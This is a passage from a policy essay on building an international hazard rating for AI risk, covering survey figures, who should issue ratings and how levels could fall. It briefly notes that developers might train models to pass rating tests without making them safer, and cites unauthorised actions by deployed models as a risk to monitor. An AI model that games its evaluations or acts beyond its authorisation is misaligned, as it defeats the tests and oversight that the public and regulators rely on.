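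The obstacle to agreeing on an action for each level is political rather than technical, because the actions cost money and people accept different amounts of risk. Company policies already assign actions to levels to some extent, and Caputo and colleagues would do so for the whole industry. In an IST survey of American national security experts, 61% thought that the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, defined as at least 10 million deaths, was at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). Forty percent gave such a catastrophe a chance of 5% or more by 2050. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, but the question is still useful for a hazard scale because respondents had to compare the risk with what they would tolerate.

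Unlike asteroids, AI developers react to warnings. They may respond to a high rating by adding safeguards, in which case the warning will look like a false alarm. They may speed up if a rival's model gets a high rating, which suggests it is powerful. Or they may train a model to do well on the tests that determine the rating, without making it safer. A useful rating would therefore give two levels, one for the risk if nobody acts and one for the risk with the planned safeguards. It would also need to include some tests that developers had not seen.

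### Who would issue the rating

AI companies have the best information and the strongest reason to report a low level. They could also profit from a high one, as the senators suspected in September 2026. Governments can demand access, but people easily suspect them of raising or holding down a level for political reasons, as the history of the terrorism colours shows. A think tank such as IST can act quickly and independently, though it depends on donors and on what companies choose to disclose.

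Caputo and colleagues think the public and governments, not companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable. This suggests that a panel of scientists from several countries could assess the evidence under published rules, much as the asteroid centres do, while governments decide in advance what to do at each level. The panel would then not have to consider what a rating would cost the industry, and a minister could not change the evidence.

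Secrecy would be a problem even for such a panel. War on the Rocks points out that evidence about AI and biological weapons depends on highly sensitive information, and that government and industry have no established way of sharing it. If the panel cannot publish its reasons, people will have to take the level on trust, as Americans did with orange alerts.

### How the level could come down

AI's abilities mostly grow, so a scale based on them alone would rise to its top level and stay there. IMD's clock, for example, has moved a net 11 minutes towards midnight since its launch. The Doomsday Clock has sometimes moved back, as in 2010, when it went from five to six minutes before midnight after its board saw more cooperation on nuclear security and climate (Medill, *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). A scale for AI could also fall if it accounted for safeguards as well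 as abilities.

The panel could also give each rating an end date, as American terrorism alerts now have. Caputo and colleagues sensibly propose wider margins of error at the higher tiers, and stronger proof before anyone narrows them. This would make a high rating hard to lower, which conflicts with letting it expire. The panel could do both if it published in advance what evidence would lower a rating, such as six months of monitored use without an unauthorised action.

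Rating particular models and uses separately would help. If a company withdrew or repaired a dangerous model, that model's rating could then fall even while the outlook for AI in general got worse. The maker of a model that anyone can download cannot take it back, so the model's rating could fall only if everyone else's defences improved.
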